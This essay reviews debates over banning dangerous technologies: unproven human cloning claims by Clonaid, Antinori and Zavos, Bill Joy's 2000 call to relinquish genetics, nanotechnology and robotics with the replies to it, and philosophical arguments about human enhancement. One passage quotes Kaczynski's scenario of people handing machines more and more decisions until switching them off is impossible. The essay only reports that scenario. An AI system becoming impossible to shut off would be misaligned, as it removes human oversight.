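The Raëlians, a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created life on Earth by genetic engineering, founded a company called Clonaid in 1997. Brigitte Boisselier, a chemist, ran it. Its laboratory in Nitro, West Virginia, closed soon after the FDA investigated it in April 2001, and the company moved to the Bahamas. On 27 December 2002 Boisselier announced that the first cloned baby, Eve, had been born the day before, and by 2004 Clonaid was claiming 14 cloned children. It never let independent scientists test any of them, saying that Eve's parents feared legal action and losing their child. Comparing Eve's DNA with that of the mother Clonaid said she was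 cloned from would have settled the matter in a few days, so few people outside the movement believe the claim.

Severino Antinori, who ran a fertility clinic in Rome, and Panayiotis Zavos, who had clinics in Kentucky and Cyprus, announced in 2001 that they would clone babies for infertile couples. In April 2002 Antinori claimed three pregnancies, two in Russia and one in an Islamic country, but no birth followed. Zavos broke with him and said that Antinori had "no clones, no laboratory, no patients and no doctors to help him", according to Progress Educational Trust's *new clone claim*.

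Zavos is the only one of these people who left a scientific record. In January 2004 he told reporters in London that he had transferred a cloned embryo to a woman's womb, and many scientists did not believe him. He and a colleague, Karl Illmensee, published the details in a minor journal in 2006. They had fused skin cells from an infertile man with three of his wife's eggs, and after three days they transferred the one embryo that had reached four cells. She did not become pregnant. The Mail & Guardian's *Medic reveals details of baby cloning experiment* (2006) reports that Zavos had by then tried with five more women, including a 52-year-old from Britain, also without success.

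In 2009 Zavos told The Independent that he had cloned 14 embryos and transferred 11 of them to four women. It is unclear how these overlap with the earlier cases. A documentary film-maker testified that he had witnessed the procedure. According to the newspaper's account, excerpted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Fertility expert*, the secret laboratory was "probably" in the Middle East, in a country with no ban. Zavos predicted a cloned baby within a year or two.

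He probably never came close to cloning a baby. Even at the 2% success rate typical of other mammals, eleven transfers would have had only about a one in five chance of a birth. The embryos he described in 2006 had at most a dozen cells, and a four-cell embryo could have developed that far using only what was already stored in the egg. Still, if his account is true, he is a clear case of someone who went abroad and worked in secret to do what other countries had forbidden.

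### Greely's puzzle

By 2020, scientists had known for nearly seven years how to clone human embryos, and for two years that cloned monkey embryos could become live monkeys. Many countries still had no ban. Yet Greely, a Stanford law professor who specialises in genetics, could find nobody who had tried to clone a child in that time or even announced a plan to. In the years after Dolly, when cloning a person was impossible, people had constantly boasted about doing it. Greely compared the silence to the dog that did nothing in the night in a Sherlock Holmes story, and invited readers to explain it.

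The law alone doesn't explain much. Greely points out that it had barely changed since the announcements of the early 2000s, and anyone who wanted a country without a ban could find one, as Zavos apparently did. But the bans did make cloning harder, because a cloner who has to leave Britain or Japan leaves behind most of the people who know how to do the work. Greely thinks the prison sentence China gave He Jiankui in 2019 for editing the genes of babies may have frightened others off, although that can't explain why the announcements had stopped before then.

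The danger to the child probably matters more. Zavos, Antinori and Boisselier defended their plans before a National Research Council panel in August 2001, arguing in part that genetic tests could screen out defective embryos. The panel answered that many defects in cloned animals appear only late in pregnancy or after birth, and that the necessary tests did not exist. Cloning had caused widespread defects in all five mammal species cloned by then. The child would bear most of the risk and could not consent to it. Zavos said he accepted the risks, but the danger would stop most doctors and prospective parents.

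A secret attempt would also be difficult, because a cloner might have to recruit dozens of women to get a single birth, see most of the pregnancies fail, and keep all the women quiet.

Someone with the skill to clone a baby usually has a career to protect. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine condemned Zavos in 2009, and a journal editor had earlier withdrawn one of his studies over what he had told reporters. After Hwang's fraud and years of unproven claims, cloning a baby looked more like the act of a crank than a path to fame. But the risk of disgrace does little to deter someone who expects to be vindicated, and Greely notes that He Jiankui was willing to take that risk.

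Demand for clones is harder to judge. In Live Science's *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?*, Greely later said there is no good reason to make a human clone. Identical twins show that two people with the same genes are different people, so a clone would not bring back a dead child. But in 2020 he had doubted that the public understood this. Grieving parents and vain billionaires might still want clones, and companies make money by cloning pets, livestock and polo ponies. Richard Gardner, a cloning expert at Oxford who supported a worldwide ban, could imagine a medical use in rare cases where a man produces no sperm.

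In principle, one determined customer is enough for the circumvention argument to hold. But a cloned birth may require dozens of embryo transfers, so in practice one customer may not be enough. Weak demand and poor odds together explain the lack of reported births better than either does alone.

Better substitutes also drew scientists away from cloning. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka made cells much like embryonic stem cells by adding a few genes to ordinary mouse cells, and in 2007 he and James Thomson did the same with human cells. These induced pluripotent stem cells need no eggs or embryos, so most of the medical case for research cloning disappeared, and many laboratories no longer had a reason to practise cloning human embryos. From 2012 gene editing offered ambitious scientists a more exciting project than cloning a person. These substitutes seem to me to best explain why interest faded when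 it did, since the danger and the law were much the same before and after.

In July 2026, the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, one of the rich men openly trying to escape death, announced that he had a clone. International Business Times UK's *Anti-Aging Influencer Bryan Johnson Says His Clone 'Lives in a Petri Dish'* (2026) reports that the clone was a dish of stem cells made from his blood. He hopes to use such cells to repair his organs.

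No credible attempt at a cloned child has come to light since Zavos's. The nearest thing is the startup R3 Bio, which reportedly pitched brainless human clones as replacement bodies (MIT Technology Review, March 2026). The company responded that it works only with microscopic structures in cell culture, though Improbable Research's *How to Not Say No, Corporately* (2026) points out that the company never said whether the report was accurate. If anyone did grow such a body, lawyers would have to argue over whether it was a "human being" under the European protocol's cloning ban.

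Scientists still use the technique. Yeung (2026), in *What's horned, fluffy, and ethically dubious?*, describes scientists cloning yaks in Tibetan laboratories more than 4,000 metres above sea level.

### What cloning does to the circumvention argument

Cloning supports the argument's claims about motive and opportunity. Several people were willing to defy the bans, and closing Clonaid's laboratory in one country only sent the company to another. No authority is known to have stopped Zavos. There would probably be cloned children by now if enforcement had been the only obstacle.

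But the argument also implies that somebody will succeed, and nobody has yet shown that they have. In 2007 a co-author of a United Nations University report called cloned people "just a matter of time" unless the world outlawed reproductive cloning. The world did not outlaw it, and the prediction has still not come true. If cloners had been producing one child every four years on average since 2013, the chance of seeing none in thirteen years would be about 4%. Over just the eight years from 2018, when the cloned monkeys were announced, it would be about 14%, so the record is stronger evidence against frequent breaches than against rare ones.

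That calculation assumes that a birth would have become known. A healthy clone would look like any other child, and only a DNA comparison with the original would reveal it. The people who tried to clone a human in the 2000s wanted publicity, and the National Research Council thought they cared more about being first than about producing reliable knowledge. A wealthy client who wanted privacy would keep the birth secret, and nobody can rule out such a case.

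It is just as hard to credit the bans with the result. There has been no confirmed birth in countries with a ban or in countries without one, so comparing them doesn't show whether the bans worked. The laws may have kept capable clinics from trying while the method was improving, or they may have forbidden something that hardly anyone would have done.

Cloning is therefore a poor precedent for either side. The circumvention argument assumes that the technology offers large benefits to whoever develops it, but cloning a person offers very little. It is an expensive and dangerous way to have a child, and the child would not be a copy in the sense that most customers want. Far more people would have a reason to break a ban on a technology that promised health, wealth or military power.

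## Bill Joy's call to give up three technologies and the replies, 2000 to 2001

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired* in April 2000, argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could destroy humanity and that people should limit their development. These technologies were expected to bring far greater benefits than cloning. He called his proposal relinquishment, meaning the choice not to develop a dangerous technology or pursue the knowledge behind it. By robotics he mainly meant machines as intelligent as people, so his proposal covered what people now call advanced AI.

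Joy was a cofounder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and had worked on the Java programming language. His doubts about technology began in 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, which predicted that humans would gain near immortality by merging with machines. The book quoted a passage arguing that people might lose control without any revolt by the machines, by handing over more and more decisions because the machines decided better, until society was too complicated for people to run and switching the machines off would be suicide. Joy then learned that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. He thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

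Joy feared the transhumanist outcome as well as this machine outcome. He doubted that people who downloaded their minds into machines would still be human, and he thought genetic engineering could divide humanity into unequal species, which would threaten the idea of equality on which democracy rests. His main argument, though, was about mass destruction:

1. Engineered organisms, tiny machines and intelligent robots could all copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but one replicator can become many.
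2. The weapons of the twentieth century required rare materials, closely guarded information or large-scale facilities. The new technologies require only knowledge.
3. An individual or a small group could therefore cause mass destruction, by accident or on purpose.
4. Companies are developing the technologies for profit, through small steps that each look sensible, and nobody has a plan for stopping.
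5. Moving into space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow those who left.
6. Defensive shields are either impossible to build in time or as dangerous as the threat.
7. Relinquishment is therefore the only realistic course.

Joy expected molecular assemblers within 20 years and thought intelligent robots possible by 2030. He relied on others for the odds of human survival. The philosopher John Leslie had put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and even Kurzweil, an optimist, gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through".

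### Drexler's shield and Joy's objection

The claim about shields was an answer to Drexler, whose defence plan relied on "active shields". *Engines of Creation* defines these as automated or partly automated systems that protect without threatening anyone. Drexler's example was a space defence that would detect missiles, determine whether a first strike had begun and try to destroy them. It would fire only at a mass launch, could treat both sides alike and would have no general commanding it from day to day, so nobody could use it to attack. A shield against replicators would work more like an immune system for the living world.

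Joy replied that nothing could prevent such an immune system from attacking the living world, as a person's immune system sometimes attacks the body. He gave little argument for this, and most immune systems do leave their own bodies alone, but Drexler's space example suggests why the worry is reasonable. The space defence is safe because it ignores anything smaller than a mass attack. A shield against replicators would have to pick out a few microscopic machines among countless harmless organisms, and it might have only days to act. Making it more sensitive would also make it attack the wrong thing more often.

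Joy extended the objection to genetics and robotics in a couple of sentences. It is weaker for genetics, since a vaccine is a defence and is rarely as dangerous as the disease. He returned to the point in a November 2001 debate with Kurzweil at Washington National Cathedral. According to an audience member's notes, *Technology and Ethics in the 21st Century* (2002), Joy said that defence was difficult and cited antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Resistance is a good reason not to rely on defences alone, since it shows they can become less effective, but it doesn't show that building them makes matters worse.

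### How Joy would enforce relinquishment

Joy thought verification would be difficult but possible. He held that a ban is generally harder to check when forbidden work looks like legitimate work. By that rule, nuclear weapons were a fairly easy case, because governments could separate most military uses from civil ones and keep the military research in national laboratories. Monitors could also detect bomb tests and measure radioactivity.

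Joy conceded that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics do not divide clearly into commercial and military uses, and he could not imagine companies leaving such valuable markets to national laboratories. Enforcement would therefore require checks like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and in computer networks as well as at physical sites. People would lose privacy and companies would have to reveal commercial secrets. Joy expected strong resistance, and suggested that new kinds of protection for intellectual property might make companies more willing to disclose information.

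Joy also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct similar to the Hippocratic oath, and to expose colleagues who broke it "even at high personal cost". He cited Hans Bethe, a veteran of the Manhattan Project, who had called on all scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction.

Joy didn't say who would carry out the inspections, what the penalties would be or which lines of research should stop. The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos doubted that anyone could choose which research to stop. In excerpts in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he points out that people still can't tell whether cars have been good or bad for society, and that Joy wanted such judgments in advance. Joy has a partial answer, because to forbid a self-copying machine, people need to know only that one accident with it could be irreversible. That is easier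 to judge than whether its benefits would outweigh its harms.

Joy's historical examples give his case little support. He called the American renunciation of biological weapons a "shining example" but left out the Soviet breach, which had been public knowledge for eight years. He also recalled the 1946 American proposal to place nuclear weapons work under an international agency. The United Nations never adopted it, and by 1955 both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry. Joy concluded from this that the chance to stop an arms race is brief. The episode also shows how hard it is for rivals to agree on a ban, even when the forbidden work is easy to recognise.

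At the debate in 2001, Joy raised a different idea, that laboratories might have to buy insurance against terrorist use of their materials. Insurers would then charge careless laboratories more. But Joy's essay had quoted an argument by David Forrest that neither a developer nor an insurer could ever cover the cost of destroying the biosphere. Insurance might make laboratories more careful about ordinary accidents and thefts, but insurers could not sensibly price the catastrophe Joy feared most.

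### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil agreed with much of Joy's account of the dangers. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he recalls that he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the dangers impossible. But he disagreed with Joy's proposal to give up the technologies, asking, "At what level are we to relinquish technology?"

The broadest proposal is to give up all technology, as Kaczynski wanted. A narrower one is to give up a whole field, such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil rejected both and accepted only fine-grained relinquishment, in which people give up particular designs or practices and keep the rest of the field. For example, the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, proposed a guideline that nanotechnologists should not build anything that could copy itself in a natural environment.

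Another proposal was to ban machines that carry their own instructions for copying themselves. In Ralph Merkle's design, called the broadcast architecture, each machine would have to get those instructions from a secure central server, whose operators could refuse to send them. Natural organisms carry their instructions in their DNA, so the method cannot work for them.

Kurzweil gave several reasons against giving up a whole field. One was that the field may have no edges. Kurzweil (2001), in *Are We Becoming an Endangered Species?*, describes nanotechnology as the end result of miniaturisation, which goes on in electronics, mechanics and biology alike, so stopping it would mean stopping almost everything. He quoted Kaczynski in support. Kaczynski had written that medicine depends on chemistry, physics, biology and computing, and that nobody can keep the good parts of technology and discard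 the bad. Kurzweil thought this was right about how deeply the two are entangled, though he drew the opposite conclusion from it. (It is also awkward for fine-grained relinquishment, which assumes that people can discard at least a few of the bad parts.)

A second reason was the benefits that would be lost. Biotechnology had already produced human insulin and better AIDS treatments, and Kurzweil expected large gains against cancer. He asked his audience to imagine telling people in the eighteenth century about the world wars and nuclear weapons, then offering them the chance to renounce future technology. They might well accept, and their descendants would still live about 35 years, mostly in poverty and hard labour. The thought experiment is persuasive against giving up technology in general, but less so against Joy's proposal, because humanity survived the dangers in the example and Joy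 was worried about dangers that nobody would survive.

Kurzweil's claim that a ban needs a totalitarian state belongs to the same thought experiment. He said that a society which decided it had enough technology would need a government like the one in *Brave New World*, which would use technology to stop technology. That is plausible for a halt to all progress, but he didn't show that it holds for a ban on one kind of machine. His own plan included computer-assisted police surveillance, and he noted with some approval that intelligence agencies already scanned telephone calls for particular words. Joy and Kurzweil both expected people to give up some privacy, but they differed over how much and for what purpose.

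Kurzweil also argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground, where it would continue "unimpeded by ethics or regulation", and give terrorists and other irresponsible people a monopoly on deadly expertise. The Soviet biological programme reached an enormous scale in secret, but a superpower funded it. People working without public funding, open journals or legal suppliers usually make slower progress. How much slower depends on what the work requires. If Joy was right that knowledge is enough, secrecy slows the work very little, and Kurzweil's objection is at its strongest.

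Joy and Kurzweil disagreed less than the titles of their essays suggest. Joy wrote about limiting "certain kinds of knowledge", and he thought that rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing. Kurzweil read him as wanting to halt nanotechnology entirely, but also said that they disagreed only about how fine-grained relinquishment should be. Fine-grained relinquishment leaves researchers a legal way to do nearly everything they want, so few have a reason to break the rules, and it lets defenders keep studying the threat. But someone who wants to release a replicator will ignore a guideline, so it mainly prevents accidents.

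### Whether computer viruses are a fair comparison

Kurzweil argued that defences could counter deliberate attacks, and he cited the computer virus as evidence. When this new kind of self-copying program appeared, people feared it could destroy the networks it spread through. Programmers built defences as viruses grew more sophisticated. Kurzweil estimated that by 2000 the damage from viruses was much less than 0.1% of the benefit people got from computers and networks.

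That figure makes sense for harm that builds up over many breaches, because people can weigh a thousand small losses against a large gain. It is of little use for judging harm that a single breach could cause. If a defence stops 99.9% of attacks and attackers make 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. That defence may be good enough for a computer network, where a breach means one more infection to clean up, but it would probably fail to stop a replicator that could consume the biosphere.

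Kurzweil anticipated part of this objection. He argued that people write computer viruses so freely, and defend against them so casually, because the viruses seldom kill anyone. If a replicator were lethal, fewer people would make one and everyone would respond far more intensely. In the example above, cutting the number of attempts to ten would reduce the chance of a breach to about 1%. So the comparison can still hold if danger deters nearly everyone. But it would deter pranksters and the merely curious, not the people Joy feared, who want mass death.

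A second difference is harder to overcome. Programmers learned to stop computer viruses by studying earlier infections. Kurzweil remarked that the computers of six or seven years before could not have coped with the viruses of 2001, which means the defences depended on years of practice against milder attacks. Defenders might get the same practice against engineered germs, since germs vary in how deadly they are, but they would get none if the first escape were the worst.

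Kurzweil's practical proposal, which doesn't depend on the comparison, was a new American research programme on defences and ethical standards, with a budget equal to those of the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health combined. For every dollar spent on new technologies, the country would spend another on protection from them. According to the audience member's notes, Joy answered that society could not afford progress because it could not afford the budget for defence against it.

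### More's reply

Max More, a philosopher and the president of the Extropy Institute, objected more sharply. In the institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, he argued that relinquishment was unworkable and unethical. *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy*, a press release from the same month (More, 2000), attributes a sentence of that piece to him, which indicates that he wrote it.

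On the first point, More said that six billion people, many of whom badly needed the benefits, would never agree to give up the technologies. He welcomed giving up particular designs where safer ones were available, but expected reckless developers to refuse even that. He therefore argued that open societies should develop the technologies faster, so that they would know enough to defend themselves.

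More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they give up little by believing and might be saved from hell. If relinquishment required little sacrifice and greatly reduced the chance of extinction, it would be the obvious choice. But More thought Joy had slanted both assumptions in favor of relinquishment. He put the chance of worldwide relinquishment at "practically zero" and thought partial relinquishment would raise the danger by disarming responsible people.

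A little algebra shows where the dispute lies. Suppose that relinquishment succeeds worldwide with probability *q*. Success lowers the chance of catastrophe by *a*, and a partial attempt raises it by *b*. Trying then lowers the overall risk only if *qa* is greater than (1 − *q*)*b*, which means that

*q* > *b* / (*a* + *b*).

If success would cut the risk by 25 percentage points and a partial attempt would raise it by five, then trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success, *q*, is above one in six, even before counting the benefits forgone. If *q* is close to zero, More's argument holds as long as *b* is positive.

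Joy had a reason to think it might be negative. In his account, the United States gave up biological weapons because they would take enormous effort to create and would then be easy for rogue states and terrorists to copy. If others depend on the leader's discoveries, the leader makes everyone safer by stopping, even if nobody else does. But More assumed that the reckless could do the research themselves. Which of them is right may depend on the technology, and neither man offered evidence about these three.

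More's ethical objection does not depend on these numbers. He called ageing and death a "serial extinction" that kills people one at a time, and thought it would be unforgivable to hold back research that might end it. He also wrote that survival alone was not enough, and that he would not necessarily choose relinquishment even if it improved humanity's odds, because he valued the search for knowledge and the effort to overcome human limits. Most people would probably find this harder to accept than his practical argument, because risking everyone's life for the sake of knowledge is different from risking only one's own.

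### Brown and Duguid on social brakes

In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, accuse both Joy and his opponents of tunnel vision. Both sides, they argue, watch a technology advance and overlook everything around it. In the 1950s, enthusiasts expected a nuclear plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours greatly slowed the spread of nuclear power.

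Brown and Duguid (2001) point out in *Don't Count Society Out* that experts in 1974 predicted about 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but the country ended up with around 100. Genetically modified crops seemed just as unstoppable in the late 1990s, until consumers and activists turned against them. The company that licensed StarLink, a modified corn, earned less than $1 million from it but faced costs of hundreds of millions after the corn contaminated other crops.

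These cases are good evidence that a profitable technology can be slowed, but weaker evidence against Joy's particular fear. Protesters and regulators can put pressure on a company that runs a reactor or grows a field of corn, because the site is large and visible and the company can lose money. They have much less power over a hidden laboratory.

Brown and Duguid also argued that nothing can copy itself without a suitable environment. Merkle had pointed out that artificial replicators work only in carefully controlled surroundings, so an early one that escaped would probably die. This is reassuring about nanotechnology but less so about engineered germs, because their makers can start from organisms that already survive in the wild. Brown and Duguid's reassurance about computers has proved wrong in one respect. They listed natural language processing among the technologies that always seemed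 about to arrive but never did, and computers now converse fluently.

Brown and Duguid also warned that exaggerating a danger can do harm. In the eighteenth century Thomas Malthus predicted that population would outgrow food, and his argument became a rationale for the harsh Poor Laws of the nineteenth. People who overestimate a technological threat may likewise come to see civil liberties as a luxury. Brown and Duguid preferred creating new institutions, as governments did for nuclear power, to relying on scientists to refuse work on principle. They were glad that Joy had raised the alarm, because a society that hears a warning can act to keep it from coming true.

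### Does the premise defeat the remedy?

Joy's case for relinquishment rests on the premise that knowledge alone will let small groups cause mass destruction. If that is true, a very large number of people could break a ban, and inspectors would have no rare material to track. Joy acknowledged this difficulty, writing that ideas, unlike uranium, need no mining or refining and that anyone can copy them freely. Enforcing such a ban would come close to the constant surveillance that Bostrom later described.

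Joy's proposed safeguards also suit large organisations better than the people he feared. Whistleblowing depends on someone inside the project, and a lone attacker has no colleagues to report him. Joy remarked that people were lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. Kaczynski's campaign lasted 17 years before his brother recognised his writing in the newspapers and informed on him, but a molecular biologist with the same aims might have needed only one attack.

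Joy's premise is less of a problem for relinquishment if the ban comes early enough. Knowledge that is easy to copy may still be hard to discover, and while only a few well-equipped laboratories can make the discovery, a ban has to restrain only them. This is presumably why Joy wanted to limit the pursuit of knowledge as well as its use. In 2000 nobody had built an assembler or an intelligent robot, so his remedy was at least consistent with his premise for those two technologies. It was probably too late for genetics, because techniques were already on sale and more than half of the world's soybeans contained genes from other organisms.

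Even an early ban would be difficult to maintain if Joy's other beliefs were right. He thought the final breakthrough might come suddenly, without the large and difficult last step that the atomic bomb had required, so inspectors might get no warning. He also expected the research to be extremely profitable, which would give even a few laboratories a strong reason to continue. His premise therefore leaves only a short period in which relinquishment could work, and he gave no way to tell when that period ends.

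The premise is only partly true for AI today. Joy expected that by 2030 manufacturers would make large numbers of machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which would have put the hardware for machine intelligence within many people's reach. Training the most capable systems still takes very large numbers of specialised chips, in data centres that few companies or states can afford, so inspectors could count the chips. But a trained model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy, and running it takes far less hardware than training it. Better methods also reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given level of ability, so unless governments keep tightening controls on chips, those controls will restrain fewer and fewer of the people who could build a dangerous system.

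## Whether to forbid human enhancement, 2001 to 2026

Joy feared disasters that one accident or attack could cause. In the same years, other writers opposed human enhancement because of the harm it might do gradually, as people made themselves and their children stronger, cleverer and longer-lived. Some expected unequal rights or even war between kinds of human, while others thought enhancement would spoil family life or people's attitude to their own talents. Few asked for an outright ban.

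### Equal rights and human nature

The political scientist Fukuyama (2004), in *Transhumanism*, warned that equality might be the first victim. His argument runs as follows:

1. People differ in beauty and intelligence, but they have equal rights because they share a human essence that matters more than these differences.
2. The most serious political fights in American history were over who counts as fully human. Women and black people won equal rights as others came to accept that being human was enough.
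3. Transhumanists want to change that essence.
4. Nobody knows what rights enhanced people would then claim, or what rights would remain to everyone else.

Fukuyama also expected people to compete. Once some had enhanced themselves, others might feel they had to follow, and most people in poor countries could not afford to. He did not trust anyone to redesign human beings, because he thought good traits are tied to bad ones. He argued that people who were never aggressive could not defend themselves, and that people who never felt jealous would not love. He thought the danger lay in small steps that each look reasonable, such as drugs that change a child's behaviour.

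Bostrom's 2004 reply, which has the same main title, *Transhumanism*, disputes the idea that equal worth depends on a single human essence. The philosopher Allen Buchanan later gave a more exact answer, treating full moral status as a threshold. Anyone who can understand reasons and answer for their actions has full moral status, and nobody gets more of it by reasoning better. People already accept this about ordinary differences in intelligence, which is why a Nobel laureate gets no more votes than anyone else.

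Buchanan's reply is a good reason to think that enhanced people would deserve no extra rights. But they might still demand them, and powerful groups have denied other people's rights over much smaller differences. Fukuyama's argument is therefore better as a political forecast than as philosophy. Even so, the forecast supports a ban only if governments' other ways of protecting equal rights, such as laws against discrimination, would fail.

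### The designed child

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected, on behalf of the child, to parents choosing their children's genes. A teenager can work out why her father pushed her towards the piano, decide that he was wrong and give it up. She cannot give up a gene that he chose for her, and she may come to feel that somebody else wrote part of her life. Children also grow up to be their parents' equals in most respects, whereas a designed person can never change places with the designer. Habermas thought that people can treat one another as equals partly because none of them designed the others.

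Habermas admitted that many children might not mind, and that some would gladly develop a talent their parents had chosen. But he argued that parents cannot know this in advance and cannot take the choice back. In his view, they may presume the child's consent only when they prevent something that almost anyone would want to avoid. In *The Future of Human Nature*, a review of Habermas's book of the same name, Levy reports that Habermas would allow only interventions that prevent very serious congenital defects.

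Sandel (2004), in *The Case Against Perfection*, also opposes enhancement but rejects the argument that it threatens the child's freedom. He argues that nobody chooses their own genes, so a child whom nobody designed is "at the mercy of the genetic lottery". He adds that concern for the child's freedom cannot explain why people feel uneasy about adults who enhance themselves.

Habermas answers the first point by saying that a lottery has no intentions, so people cannot resent chance in the way they can resent another person's plan for them. But then the wrong depends on where the genes came from and hardly at all on what they do. If two children had the same genes and the same opportunities, one by luck and one by design, only the second would have a complaint. The argument is most persuasive against narrow designs, such as engineering a child to be a swimmer. It is much weaker against strengthening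 a child's immune system, which helps in almost any life and which Habermas himself thought compatible with medicine.

### Talents as gifts

Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, objects to the attitude behind enhancement. He thinks people should regard their talents, and above all their children, as gifts they did not design and cannot fully control. He argues that parents who pick a child's traits are trying to control what they should accept, and that this damages their relationship with the child even if the child is not harmed. He does not object to medicine, which he thinks allows natural abilities to flourish.

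Defenders of enhancement ask why parents may buy tutors and tennis camps for their children but not safe genetic improvements. Sandel agrees that the two are similar in spirit, and concludes that something is wrong with high-pressure parenting as well.

Sandel also expects enhancement to have public consequences. A coach who now blames a basketball player for standing in the wrong place might one day blame him for being too short. People share the risk of illness through health insurance because they don't know who will fall ill, and those who were sure of good health would leave the pool. Similarly, he argues, successful people owe something to the less fortunate because they did nothing to earn their talents. If they came to see those talents as achievements, they might stop believing they owe anything.

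Nobody has tested this prediction, and there are reasons to doubt it. Many governments require everyone to join an insurance scheme. A child whose parents bought her a better memory has done no more to earn it than a child who was born with one, so she would owe others just as much. Laws are also a clumsy way to change attitudes. Someone can think it is wrong for parents to design a child without wanting the law to forbid it. Crooked Timber's *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), a sympathetic review of the book that grew out of Sandel's essay, notes that he does not explicitly advocate prohibition.

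### A treaty to protect the species

Three lawyers did want prohibition. In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) drafted a treaty that would oblige its members to forbid starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with an embryo, egg or sperm deliberately altered in a way that descendants would inherit. They wanted both acts to become international crimes. Members would also have to regulate fertility clinics, and no country could exempt itself from any of the treaty's terms.

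They thought the medical danger to the children was reason enough for a treaty, but they had two further arguments. The first was that altering the species affects everybody, so no scientist or company has the right to decide on it, and only a body that represents the whole world could. The second was that a ban puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to go ahead, who must first persuade legislators to change the law.

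The other argument was that genetic alteration could lead to genocide. If parents succeeded in making "better" children, a new species or subspecies might emerge. Its members might see ordinary people as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter, and ordinary people might attack them first out of fear. The lawyers therefore called genetic alteration a potential weapon of mass destruction and unaccountable researchers potential bioterrorists.

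Weapons are a poor comparison for human enhancement. A released germ can kill millions within months, while a new kind of human would emerge only after many thousands of births over several generations, and governments could respond at any point. Because the harm would require many breaches, a treaty that stopped most of them would largely achieve its purpose.

Annas and colleagues took seriously the argument that people would get around a ban. Richard Seed had responded to threats of an American ban on cloning by talking of a clinic in Mexico or a project in Japan, and they concluded that only a worldwide ban could be effective. The biologist Lee Silver had argued that parents would want genetic advantages for their children just as they want good schools, and that the market would supply them whatever governments did. Annas and colleagues replied that nearly every government already condemned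 human cloning, which gave the world a rare chance to start controlling biotechnology. They cited, but did not really answer, Gregory Stock's objection that every country would gain by staying out of the treaty and capturing the business. They left the details of monitoring for later negotiation.

National laws also had gaps. In November 2001 a British judge ruled that the law on embryos did not cover cloned ones, because it defined an embryo as the product of fertilisation. About two weeks later Parliament made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman, and a higher court then reversed the ruling. The case suggests that a careless definition can open a loophole and that an attentive government can close it quickly.

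### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspected that much of the opposition to enhancement came from status quo bias, an irrational preference for whatever already exists. They cite a survey of California electricity customers, some with reliable service and others with much less reliable service. Researchers offered both groups the same kinds of trade-off between price and reliability. About 60% of the customers with good service chose to keep it, and fewer than 6% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. About 58% of the customers with bad service also chose to keep what they had, and again fewer than 6% wanted the other group's more reliable service.

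Bostrom and Ord proposed a way to detect the same bias in judgments about enhancement. Their main example is intelligence:

1. Suppose that a safe and affordable treatment would make everyone slightly more intelligent. An opponent expects the overall results to be bad, perhaps because people would grow bored or invent worse weapons.
2. Ask the opponent whether it would be good to make everyone slightly less intelligent. Almost nobody thinks so.
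3. The opponent must then believe that human intelligence now sits at a peak, where a small move in either direction makes things worse.
4. Most points on a curve are not peaks, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present level happened to be one.
5. The opponent therefore has to explain why it is. Without an explanation, status quo bias is the likelier source of the belief.

Sometimes there is a good explanation, as with the human heart, which evolution has probably made about the right size. But evolution's limit on brain size may no longer be right. Bigger brains once meant more dangerous births and a greater need for scarce food, but modern people have caesarean sections and supermarkets. The disruption from a change can also outweigh its benefits. If everyone grew four inches taller, people would have to replace their clothes, cars and doorways and would gain almost nothing,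 so Bostrom and Ord see no case for it. They argue that society would have to adjust to higher intelligence only once and would benefit permanently.

A second version of the test deals with such costs more directly. In this scenario, a poison gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage, which doctors can offset with a gene therapy whose effects are permanent. Most people would want the therapy. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and everyone will become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning unless somebody adds more. Hardly anyone would want to add more. But letting the poison disappear has the same result as using the therapy for enhancement in the first place, so someone who accepts one needs a reason to reject the other.

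Bostrom and Ord also apply the test to inequality. If only the rich could buy the treatment, they ask, would society be better off if the rich suffered slight brain damage instead? They also ask whether it was wrong to teach anybody to read while only elites had access to education. The literacy example is less reassuring than it seems, because a poor adult can still learn to read, but nobody can go back and choose different genes for an adult who was born without the advantage.

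Opponents of enhancement have other ways to respond. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that Sandel may pass the test, because he seems to think parents should have less influence over their children's traits than they do now. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to keep existing valuable things even when they could replace them with something better. Someone who agrees can oppose a change in either direction without claiming that both would make things worse. The test concerns only consequences, so it doesn't address the claim that designing a child violates the child's rights.

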